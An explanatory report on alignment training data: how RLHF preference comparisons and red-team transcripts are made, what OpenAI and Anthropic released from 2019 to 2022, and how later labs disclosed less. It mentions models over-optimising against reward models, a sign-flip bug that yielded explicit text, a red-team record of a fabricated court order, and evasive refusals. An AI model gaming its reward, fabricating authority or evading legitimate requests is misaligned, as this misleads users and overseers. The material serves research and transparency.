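# Why frontier AI labs largely stopped releasing alignment training data after 2022

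## What is alignment training data, and how is it made?

Alignment training data is the material AI developers use to shape a language model's behavior after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, admit ignorance or refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it to do these things in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. The data for post-training came at first mostly from people, who wrote example answers, chose between answers, or tried to make a model misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier labs (companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability), published several of these datasets between 2019 and 2022, but such releases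 have since become rare.

A fairly small amount of this data can change a model a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts and human rankings of responses to about 33,000. Labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

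### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls RLHF an important tool for deploying the latest systems. The basic unit of RLHF data is a comparison between two responses.

A user might ask a model whether a landlord may keep a deposit because the paint has faded. Most of OpenAI's prompts for InstructGPT came in roughly this way, from customers trying out earlier models on a web page with a notice that their prompts could be used for training. OpenAI filtered personal details out of the training prompts and took no more than 200 from any one user. Labellers had to write the first prompts themselves, because customers seldom sent the older GPT-3 models anything phrased as an instruction.

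The next step is to generate two responses. Response A explains that tenants do not usually pay for ordinary wear, and suggests checking the lease and asking the landlord for an itemised list. Response B declares that the landlord has broken the law and owes three times the deposit. Both can come from one model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time, or from two different models. Labs prefer responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, called on-policy data. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI showed its labellers four to nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

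A labeller reads the responses and picks the better one. Labs ask for a choice because both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book. The labeller follows annotation guidelines, which are written instructions on what counts as a better response. Early on, OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic, by contrast, largely left its workers to their own idea of "helpful" and "harmful", though it did tell them that lying isn't helpful, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Under either approach, the labeller should choose A because response B asserts a legal penalty without evidence. A labeller who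 doesn't check may well choose B. Anthropic did not expect its workers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strongly they preferred one response to another. The lab dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest equally, so each training example consisted of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the worker preferred that response to the other. A model can still learn from the pair even if both responses are wrong.

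### How a choice becomes a score

In RLHF the language model does not learn from the labellers' choices directly, as it does in some later methods such as direct preference optimization. The lab first builds a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it gives a single number for a prompt and response together. The numbers get their meaning from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that a judge picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of the combined strength. If each strength is *e* raised to the power of the response's score, the formula becomes:

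**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller prefers A (1/(1 + *e*^−0.8) ≈ 0.69). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. It is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller chose B. After each comparison, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in scores is 0.31 in size if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B, so the less expected choice has more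 than twice the effect on that difference.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 69%. Disagreement among labellers determines how large that difference should be. If 69 labellers out of 100 choose A and 31 choose B, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.8. If all 100 choose A, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In practice a pair often has a single label, and the reward model has to infer the split from similar pairs. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

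In the last step the language model itself learns. It answers a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 in OpenAI's case, with no human label attached to any of them. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score:

**reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before this step)**

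The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements, and a language model optimised against it for long enough will produce answers that the reward model scores higher than the labellers would. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement was no longer real.

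### Four kinds of record

Comparisons are one of several kinds of alignment data, and a lab that announces a "dataset" may mean any of the four kinds below. The records in the table are invented.

| Kind | What it is for | An invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Training a model to imitate a good answer | Prompt: explain a rental deposit to a first-time tenant. Answer, written by a labeller: "A deposit is money the landlord holds in case you leave damage or unpaid rent." |
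| Preference data | Fitting a reward model | Prompt: may my landlord keep the deposit over faded paint? Chosen: response A. Rejected: response B. Labeller: no. 17. |
| Red-team data | Finding bad behaviour, and training against it | Transcript in which a tester, posing as a landlord, gets the model to draft a letter citing a court order that does not exist. Tester's rating: 4 out of 4, full success. |
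| Evaluation dataset | Measuring a model | Question: who normally pays for ordinary wear, landlord or tenant? Scoring: one point for "landlord". |

OpenAI used demonstrations first, to get GPT-3 answering instructions at all, and collected most of its comparisons on the model that resulted.

Red-team data and preference data can overlap. Anthropic asked its red-teamers to pick the *more harmful* of two responses at every turn, so that they could draw out the most harmful behavior possible. Anyone who uses those records to train a harmless assistant has to treat the response that wasn't chosen as the preferred one. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this method had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers choose the better response instead.

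An evaluation dataset may look just like preference data without revealing anything about how a model was trained. Anthropic had earlier published a set of comparisons for testing whether a model favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one item, written entirely by people, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better response admits to not knowing, while the worse one is fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the worse one. Outsiders can learn a good deal from such an item about where reward models fail, but they would need the comparisons used to train those models to find out why.

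### Who supplies the labels

Paid labellers produced the early datasets. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom it hired through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, a data vendor. Data vendors recruit and manage labellers for AI developers. Anthropic recruited on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data.

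Chatbot users are a second source. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two responses side by side and asked which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users judge answers to questions they really had, but they follow no guidelines, and the lab knows little about why they clicked.

The remaining source is another model. It gets a prompt, two responses and some written criteria, and chooses between the responses. These choices are called AI feedback. Lambert writes that outsiders don't know how the leading labs now divide the work between people and models.

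### Why outsiders want the records

People can see that a finished model flatters its users, for example, or refuses harmless requests. To learn why, they need to know what the labellers rewarded, and the raw records are the best evidence of that.

Alignment training records can show who made each judgement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large. To test how far those preferences carried over to other people, they divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop is reassuring, but all the labellers were recruited through the same process. With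 records that identify each labeller, even by number alone, an outsider could repeat the test, dividing the labellers in other ways.

The instructions given to labellers matter just as much. During training, OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might be harmful. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, a change nobody could have worked out from the model. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert notes that such instructions normally never leave the lab. OpenAI published its full InstructGPT guidelines, but the document later disappeared from the web, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. He argues that outsiders need both the guidelines and the labels to check whether a model reflects what its labellers were told to reward.

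Labellers often disagree about which answer is better. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of this disagreement will come from carelessness and some from real differences over what a good answer is. Researchers can't tell these apart from an average agreement rate, but they might be able to from individual records, if several people judged the same pair and the lab kept each answer.

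### Open weights are not open data

Many companies let anyone download a model's weights (its parameters), and the press often calls such models "open". Releasing the weights does not release any of the records described above, including the prompts, the rejected responses, the labellers' identities and the guidelines. In the pipeline OpenAI used for InstructGPT, only the reward model trains on the comparisons, and the language model receives only the reward model's scores.

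The G7 (2026) wrote this distinction into a non-binding vocabulary that its digital ministers adopted in Paris in May. "Open Weights AI" covers the weights and the code needed to run them. Only the top tier, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires full training data. One tier down, developers who cannot legally or technically share some data may instead describe it, including how it was labelled. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it told customers that they could run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Neither use requires the original training data, which helps explain why weights are the part that companies release. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests and compares models, found data releases much rarer than weight releases. It cited OpenAI's gpt-oss models as a prominent example of open weights with little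 else disclosed, and contrasted them with OLMo 3, which the research institute AI2 released with its post-training dataset.

*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide to the European Open Source AI Index, explains that the index judges pretraining data and later training data separately, and accepts any of four things as disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A model can therefore pass as "open data" without making any records available. Even a complete dataset is hard to reproduce without an account of how people collected it. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

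## What did OpenAI and Anthropic release between 2019 and 2022?

OpenAI first published preference data for a language model in September 2019, more than three years before it launched ChatGPT. It later released comparisons from a 2020 project on summarization and a 2021 project on question answering, and Anthropic published two datasets in 2022. The tasks gradually became more like what a chatbot does. The first labellers judged short continuations of book passages, while the last ones held whole conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful.

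### Stories and summaries, 2019

The 2019 data came from an early attempt to apply RLHF to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest language model, on four tasks: continuing a book passage in a positive tone, continuing one in vivid descriptive language, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. For each prompt, a labeller picked the best of four outputs.

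Scale AI supplied the labellers. The researchers sent the company written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. The style tasks needed very little data. After 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for description.

Summarisation took 60,000 choices and went less well. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, though they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the message better. OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), suggests that labellers favoured copying because their instructions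 told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and because a labeller in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly.

When choosing among four outputs, where chance agreement would be 25%, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with Scale's labellers only 38% of the time on positive tone and 46% on Reddit summaries. Some of that gap comes from hard choices between similar outputs, but the labellers were also rewarding something the researchers hadn't asked for.

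An accident in the same project showed that preference data can also train a model to do the opposite of what labellers want. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so by morning the model was producing fluent text that was almost all sexually explicit.

OpenAI released some of the labels from its main experiments, along with code for training a reward model. The project's code repository, *lm human preferences*, documents the format of the questions and labels but leaves out the code that generated them. The public code also worked only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, while the responses in the data came from a larger one. Outsiders could therefore study what the labellers chose and test the explanation about copying, but they couldn't simply rerun the main experiments.

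### Better summaries and answers from the web, 2020–2021

For its next dataset, OpenAI kept to summaries but changed how it managed the people who judged them. Its blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about 80 contractors it found through third-party vendor sites. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which gave them much less reason to hurry. Researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held one-on-one video calls with them, and tracked how often the contractors' choices matched their own.

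*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 64,832 comparisons. In each comparison, a contractor read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and chose the better summary. The contractors came from Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. The researchers worked mainly with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

This time the method worked. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those of a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original posters' own 70% of the time. Labellers tended to like longer summaries, so the models learned to write up to the length limit. When OpenAI controlled for length, the figure fell to 65%. The models also summarised news articles well, although all the human feedback was on Reddit posts.

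The researchers also had people judge summaries from models trained increasingly hard against the reward model. Past a certain point, the summaries got worse. Anthropic measured a related failure two years later by splitting its comparisons in half.

The repository for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) includes code to run the trained models. A public directory lists its licence only as "other", so anyone who wants to reuse the material has to read the terms. The computing power required was a bigger obstacle to repeating the whole experiment. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one specialised processor running for most of a year. OpenAI's summary comparisons were useful without repeating that training. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues mixed them into the training data for one of their own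 reward models to test whether a specialised skill would interfere with helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that it did not.

The third OpenAI dataset came from WebGPT, a 2021 version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering a question. *awesome llm human preference datasets*, an index on GitHub, lists it as having about 20,000 comparisons, which OpenAI used to train WebGPT's reward model. Each record holds a question, two answers and a human score for each answer. The scores show how far apart the labeller thought the answers were, which a simple choice between them would not. The dataset also differed from the earlier ones in subject, because labellers judging factual answers have to decide whether a claim is true, while summaries can be checked against a page of text. Bai and colleagues group WebGPT with research on truthfulness for this reason.

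### Helpful and harmless conversations, 2022

Anthropic's first preference dataset, HH-RLHF, covered open-ended conversation. A worker typed a message to an AI assistant and chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers could ask for help with anything that involved only text. When they ran short of ideas, Anthropic suggested having the assistant rewrite a Reddit post as a newspaper article, or asking it whether it had a family, to see whether it would admit to being an AI.

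Bai and colleagues collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, using two slightly different versions of the interface. In the helpfulness version, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, so conversations tended to improve as they went on. In the red-team version, workers chose the more harmful reply, so conversations tended to get worse.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because an assistant that refuses every request is harmless but useless, while one that always complies will help with harmful requests, such as planning a bank robbery. Anthropic measured this conflict by training reward models mainly on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness collection and testing them on the other, where they did much worse than chance. A reward model trained on both learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, and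 larger models were less affected by changes in the mixture. Because the collections are separate, anyone who downloads them can choose how much of each to use.

The comparisons came in three batches, each with better models writing the replies. Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters.

| Batch | What wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
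| Base | A model that Anthropic had taught to act as if each conversation began with examples of a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Usually 16 candidate replies from that model, ranked by a reward model trained on the base batch | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The total is about 162,000 comparisons, nearly three-quarters of them about helpfulness. Anthropic kept replacing the models because a reward model learns little about excellent answers from comparisons between mediocre ones. The later batches contained better answers, and workers preferred the models trained on those batches. Bai and colleagues caution that the workers were probably getting better at the task too, so the improvement may not all be due to fresh data.

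Almost all of the red-team comparisons in the table come from the earliest and least capable assistant. This is a weakness in the dataset, because the online batch has no information on how people attacked Anthropic's later RLHF models.

About 30 regular workers received the priority tasks, roughly half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. A larger pool on Mechanical Turk did mostly red-teaming. During the online phase, the Upwork workers could also edit a reply, and Anthropic recorded the edited version as better than the original. A person therefore partly wrote some of the "chosen" replies, though these cases make up less than 10% of the online batch.

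Anthropic used this data to train an assistant whose answers its crowdworkers preferred to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this result because many of the writers' questions were easy. Their other main finding, which mattered more to the field at the time, was that Anthropic's models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well or better on standard tests after RLHF, though its small models did worse. Many researchers had suspected that alignment training would make models less capable.

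Anthropic put the helpfulness comparisons online with the paper in April 2022 and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Both are now in the same public repository. The *Anthropic HH-RLHF* page on AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset portal, lists the licence as MIT, which allows commercial use.

### Nearly 39,000 attacks, 2022

In August 2022 Anthropic published its red-team transcripts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. The workers could attack on any subject. For each attack, they wrote a line about their plan, talked to the assistant, usually for up to four turns, and then rated their success from 0 to 4. They didn't know which model they were attacking.

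There were twelve models, in three sizes and four types. The plain model had seen a single example of a conversation. The prompted model had seen 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies and kept the two that a reward model scored as least harmful, for the worker to choose between. The RLHF model had trained against the same kind of reward model. The attacks divide up as follows:

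| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received 46% of all attacks because Anthropic was using comparisons from those conversations to train its reward model for harmlessness, so the dataset is partly a by-product of training.

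Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack by either measure, although Ganguli and colleagues thought these models often avoided harm by being evasive. Prompting made no clear difference, which surprised them because it had worked well in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. The paper's best-known result is that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow. This trend appears when the reward model scores the replies, but RLHF had trained the models to raise that same score. The workers' own ratings of their success show no clear trend with size.

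Those ratings are not very reliable either. People disagreed about what counts as getting an assistant to say something bad. When reviewers rated the attacks in 1,000 of the transcripts again, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

The published records are unusually detailed. Each includes the transcript, the model's size and type, the worker's plan and rating, the reward model's score and a numeric worker ID. About 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at it than others, so anyone who ignored these differences could mistake a weak attacker for a safe model. Ganguli and colleagues used the IDs to check for this and found that their main results held, and outsiders can run the same check.

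Anthropic kept the reward model private and filtered out transcripts that seemed to contain addresses, identity numbers or other personal details. Its staff had also found attacks that don't appear in the data, such as asking the assistant to play a malevolent character. The published set contains the attacks that a few hundred crowdworkers thought to try, mostly without expert knowledge. None of them asked for malicious code, for example.

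Anthropic estimated that it paid crowdworkers at least $60,000, or roughly $1.50 per attack. Engineers' time and the cost of training and running the models raised the total at least tenfold, to $15 or more per attack. Few university groups could have spent $600,000 on one dataset, and Ganguli and colleagues gave the expense as a reason to share it. They also considered that someone might use the transcripts to train a harmful model, but decided that publication would do more good than harm.

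### Why release was easy

The best-documented advantage of these datasets is that they contained few, if any, private conversations with customers. OpenAI took its 2019 and 2020 texts from books, news articles and public Reddit posts. Anthropic's workers made up their own messages. The red-teamers knew that Anthropic might publish their transcripts without names, and were told to leave out personal details. But in the same period, OpenAI built InstructGPT largely on customers' prompts, and it kept the model's comparisons private. Bai and colleagues noted that organisations could cite users' privacy as a reason for secrecy, and proposed keeping alignment data apart from commercial data so that labs could share it.

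The responses also came from research models. Anthropic didn't open its chatbot Claude to the public until March 2023, so the failures it published were not those of a product people were paying for. This probably made managers more willing to publish, although this is an inference. Ganguli and colleagues listed bad press among the possible downsides of release, and bad press does less damage to a company with no product on sale.

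Using a vendor did not prevent OpenAI from publishing data in 2019 and 2020, though later contracts may have differed. Scale AI collected the 2019 labels, and vendors supplied at least some of the labellers in 2020, yet OpenAI published data from both projects. Anthropic could publish its red-team data freely because it had hired the labellers itself, and it reported that no third party had placed restrictions on the data.

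The evidence is weakest on whether a lack of competition explains these releases. None of the papers gives a lack of rivals as its reason for publishing. All five projects predate ChatGPT, and it is reasonable to infer that preference data looked less valuable before chatbots had a mass market. But commercial worries had already arisen by April 2022, when Bai and colleagues warned that safety would suffer if alignment became tied up with "commercial moats", meaning advantages that keep competitors out. They also complained that releasing alignment data was not standard practice even among alignment researchers.

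The early releases came from a few teams with members in common, rather than from a general custom of openness at the labs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper, left to help found Anthropic, and co-wrote both of its 2022 papers. Some of the early openness may have come from the convictions of a small group, which would have made it easy to lose once their companies had products to protect.

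## How did model papers come to describe preference data without releasing it?

In March 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described its training data in detail, but the company kept the preference comparisons private. Anthropic put the comparisons behind its research assistant online the next month. Later developers kept their comparisons private, as OpenAI had, and most published less detail about their training data than OpenAI did.

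### What OpenAI disclosed about InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training demonstrations, while customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 training prompts (80%) in the comparisons. Releasing the comparisons in full would therefore have meant releasing thousands of messages from customers. Those customers had seen a notice about training future models, and accepting that is a smaller step than accepting publication.

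Ouyang and colleagues don't give an exact number of comparisons. They say only that the ranked pairs outnumbered the prompts by an order of magnitude. At six to 36 pairs per prompt, the total was between 200,000 and 1.2 million before OpenAI dropped ties.

OpenAI also reported that about 46% of its customers' prompts asked the model to write something, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. Public training collections of the time consisted largely of classification and question answering, because software can score such tasks automatically, but those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's output to that of GPT-3 models OpenAI had trained on two of the public collections, FLAN and T0, 78% and 79% of the time respectively. Other developers learned from this that the public data had the wrong mix of tasks, but OpenAI didn't release its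 own prompts, which had a better mix.

The paper is just as detailed about the labellers. OpenAI chose people who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. Of the nineteen labellers who answered an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Screenshots of the labelling page show that labellers rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking the whole set. The private records therefore contain these ratings and answers as well as the rankings.

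The guidelines OpenAI published were for its final evaluation. They told labellers to usually favour the more truthful and harmless response, but let them choose a much more helpful one if it was only slightly worse in those respects and the subject wasn't high-stakes, like medicine or loan applications. OpenAI kept revising its instructions during the project, and the training comparisons followed earlier versions, which put helpfulness first.

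Even the example prompts in the paper are fictional ones that researchers wrote to resemble real prompts. OpenAI did release some of the models' outputs, but only for public benchmark tasks.

### OpenAI's reasons for saying less about GPT-4

A year later, and less than four months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed much less. OpenAI said it had pretrained GPT-4 on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned it with RLHF, but gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

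Labs rarely give reasons for withholding information. OpenAI did, but its sentence covers everything from hardware to data and doesn't mention preference data specifically. OpenAI may have withheld some items mainly because of competitors and others mainly for safety, and it did not say which reason mattered more. It did accept that secrecy had a downside. It planned to show further technical details to outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

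OpenAI disclosed more about the preferences it used to *test* GPT-4. It collected 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and from its service for developers, and labellers preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of them. The labellers didn't know which model had written each response, and OpenAI randomised the order. It also removed very short prompts and those containing personal details, sexual content or hate speech.

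In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of language models to see what their developers had disclosed about alignment. For GPT-4, he found statements that OpenAI had collected additional comparisons for its reward models and had mixed in comparisons made by a model to reduce invented facts. He did not find how many of either kind OpenAI used or who the labellers were.

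### Meta's 1.4 million comparisons

Meta went back to long descriptions in July 2023. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) complained that the companies behind ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude often didn't make their alignment step transparent or easy to reproduce, and that this held back alignment research. They described Meta's own method thoroughly and hoped that others would use the description to reproduce models like theirs.

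Meta's paper describes the process thoroughly. A labeller wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, chose one, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Unlike Anthropic, Meta used these ratings to train its reward model, so that a strong preference pushed the two responses' scores further apart. Meta collected new comparisons every week, using responses from its latest models, to keep the reward model accurate for them.

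Meta collected comparisons about helpfulness and safety separately. In the safety set, labellers also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of these comparisons and both were unsafe in 35%. In the remaining 18%, only the preferred response was safe. Meta excluded any comparison in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

Touvron and colleagues also set Meta's comparisons beside seven public datasets:

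| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 234 |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 240 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 | 35 |
| Anthropic, helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 88 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 1.0 | 139 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 46 |
| Synthetic GPT-J (made by a model) | 33,139 | 1.0 | 110 |
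| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 189 |

OpenAI reported 64,832 comparisons of summaries in its paper, but Chalkidis counts about 179,000 in the released data. The public files evidently contain more than OpenAI reported.

Meta had nearly as many comparisons as the seven public datasets combined. More than two-thirds of the public comparisons came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the "preference" is readers' votes on different answers. Meta had about four times as many comparisons as the table lists for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Its conversations were also longer, and multiplying the number of comparisons by the average length of an example gives Meta roughly 30 times as much text as Anthropic.

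Outsiders can download the public datasets, but Meta published only totals and averages for its own. They can't check, for instance, whether Meta's labellers favoured long answers, as OpenAI's had with summaries. Meta released the weights of its base and chat models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. It held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it hadn't had time to red-team it properly. Its list of releases includes no reward models and no data. Chalkidis found no public preference dataset from any of the Llama projects.

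Meta also described its demonstrations without releasing the dataset. It set aside millions of examples from other sources, used 27,540 that it had commissioned through vendors, and reported that its results improved notably. Touvron and colleagues printed two of the commissioned examples in the main text, a poem about the first ten chemical elements and a polite refusal to insult the user.

Outsiders cannot check some of Meta's results without the data. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the labeller's choice 72.0% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 63.2% of the time on Meta's own. On Meta's data, GPT-4 predicted the choice 58.6% of the time, and a public reward model from the Open Assistant project did so 53.8% of the time. Anyone can rerun the Open Assistant model on Anthropic's comparisons, but only Meta can repeat the tests on Meta's comparisons, which best support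 its claim to have the better reward model for its own chatbot.

Meta itself used preference data that other labs had released. It trained its first reward models on public comparisons while it waited for its own, and kept some in the final mixture because they appeared to do no harm and might help the models handle unfamiliar answers. It trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

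The Llama 2 case weakens some explanations for secrecy. Customer privacy could explain why OpenAI withheld the InstructGPT data, but Meta's labellers wrote their own prompts. Meta also can't have been very worried about showing how its chatbot answers people, since anyone could download it. Safety is a plausible reason to withhold the comparisons in which both responses were unsafe, but a weak reason to withhold the helpfulness set. Competition and contracts with vendors remain possible explanations, and the Llama 2 paper doesn't establish which applied.

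### Shorter accounts from Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic said little about its human comparisons once Claude was a product. In the Claude 2 document (July 2023), quoted by Chalkidis, Anthropic said it had added some human feedback in languages other than English, but not how much. For Claude 3, in March 2024, it said that several "data work platforms" managed workers who chose between outputs, rated them and tried to provoke unsafe behaviour. It said much the same for Claude 4 a year later. Anthropic did publish the constitution it used for AI feedback, but that is a list of principles for a model to apply, separate from the instructions given to its human labellers.

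Google's reports on Gemini 1 and Gemini 1.5 are even vaguer. Google said that human raters compared responses and commented on individual ones, and that it considered the raters' gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects. Chalkidis could not tell whether those projects included the preference data, and found no figures for its size.

Meta's Llama 3 paper of July 2024 gives more detail on method. Labellers could now edit the response they had chosen, so some records rank three responses, with the edited one first. Meta also dropped pairs whose two responses were too similar. But Chalkidis found no total for the comparisons, only a statement that Meta had improved the quantity and quality of its data. Meta also said that most of its training data at this stage came from models. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, released in 2025, according to *Transparency in AI Is on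 the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

The table below compares what the developers disclosed about their preference data. The entries for Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 rely on Chalkidis. Anthropic's 2022 assistant is included for contrast because it is the only one with public records.

| Model | Amount | Guidelines | Labellers | Filtering | Raw records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
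| InstructGPT (2022) | Number of prompts, rough number of pairs | Full text for the final evaluation | About 40, with screening and demographics | Personal details, near-duplicates, long prompts | No |
| Anthropic's research assistant (2022) | About 162,000 comparisons | Excerpts and screenshots | Recruitment and demographics | Weakest preferences | Yes |
| GPT-4 (2023) | None | None | None | None | No |
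| Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 comparisons, with average lengths | Summary of the criteria | Screening tests, perhaps only for demonstrations | Pairs where the labeller preferred the only unsafe response | No |
| Claude 2 and 3 (2023–2024) | None | None for labellers | Unnamed platforms, list of tasks | None | No |
| Gemini 1 and 1.5 (2023–2024) | None | None for labellers | General remarks on diversity | None | No |
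| Llama 3 (2024) | No total | Editing step described | None | Pairs with similar responses | No |

Chalkidis graded each set of documents on ten questions, from 0 for no information to 4 for an account that would satisfy open-science standards. Only the GPT, Claude and Llama families had good early grades, and the grades of all three fell sharply in later versions. His survey runs to GPT-5, in August 2025. By then, he writes, the newest documents from OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain how the companies used human preferences, or whether they still used them.

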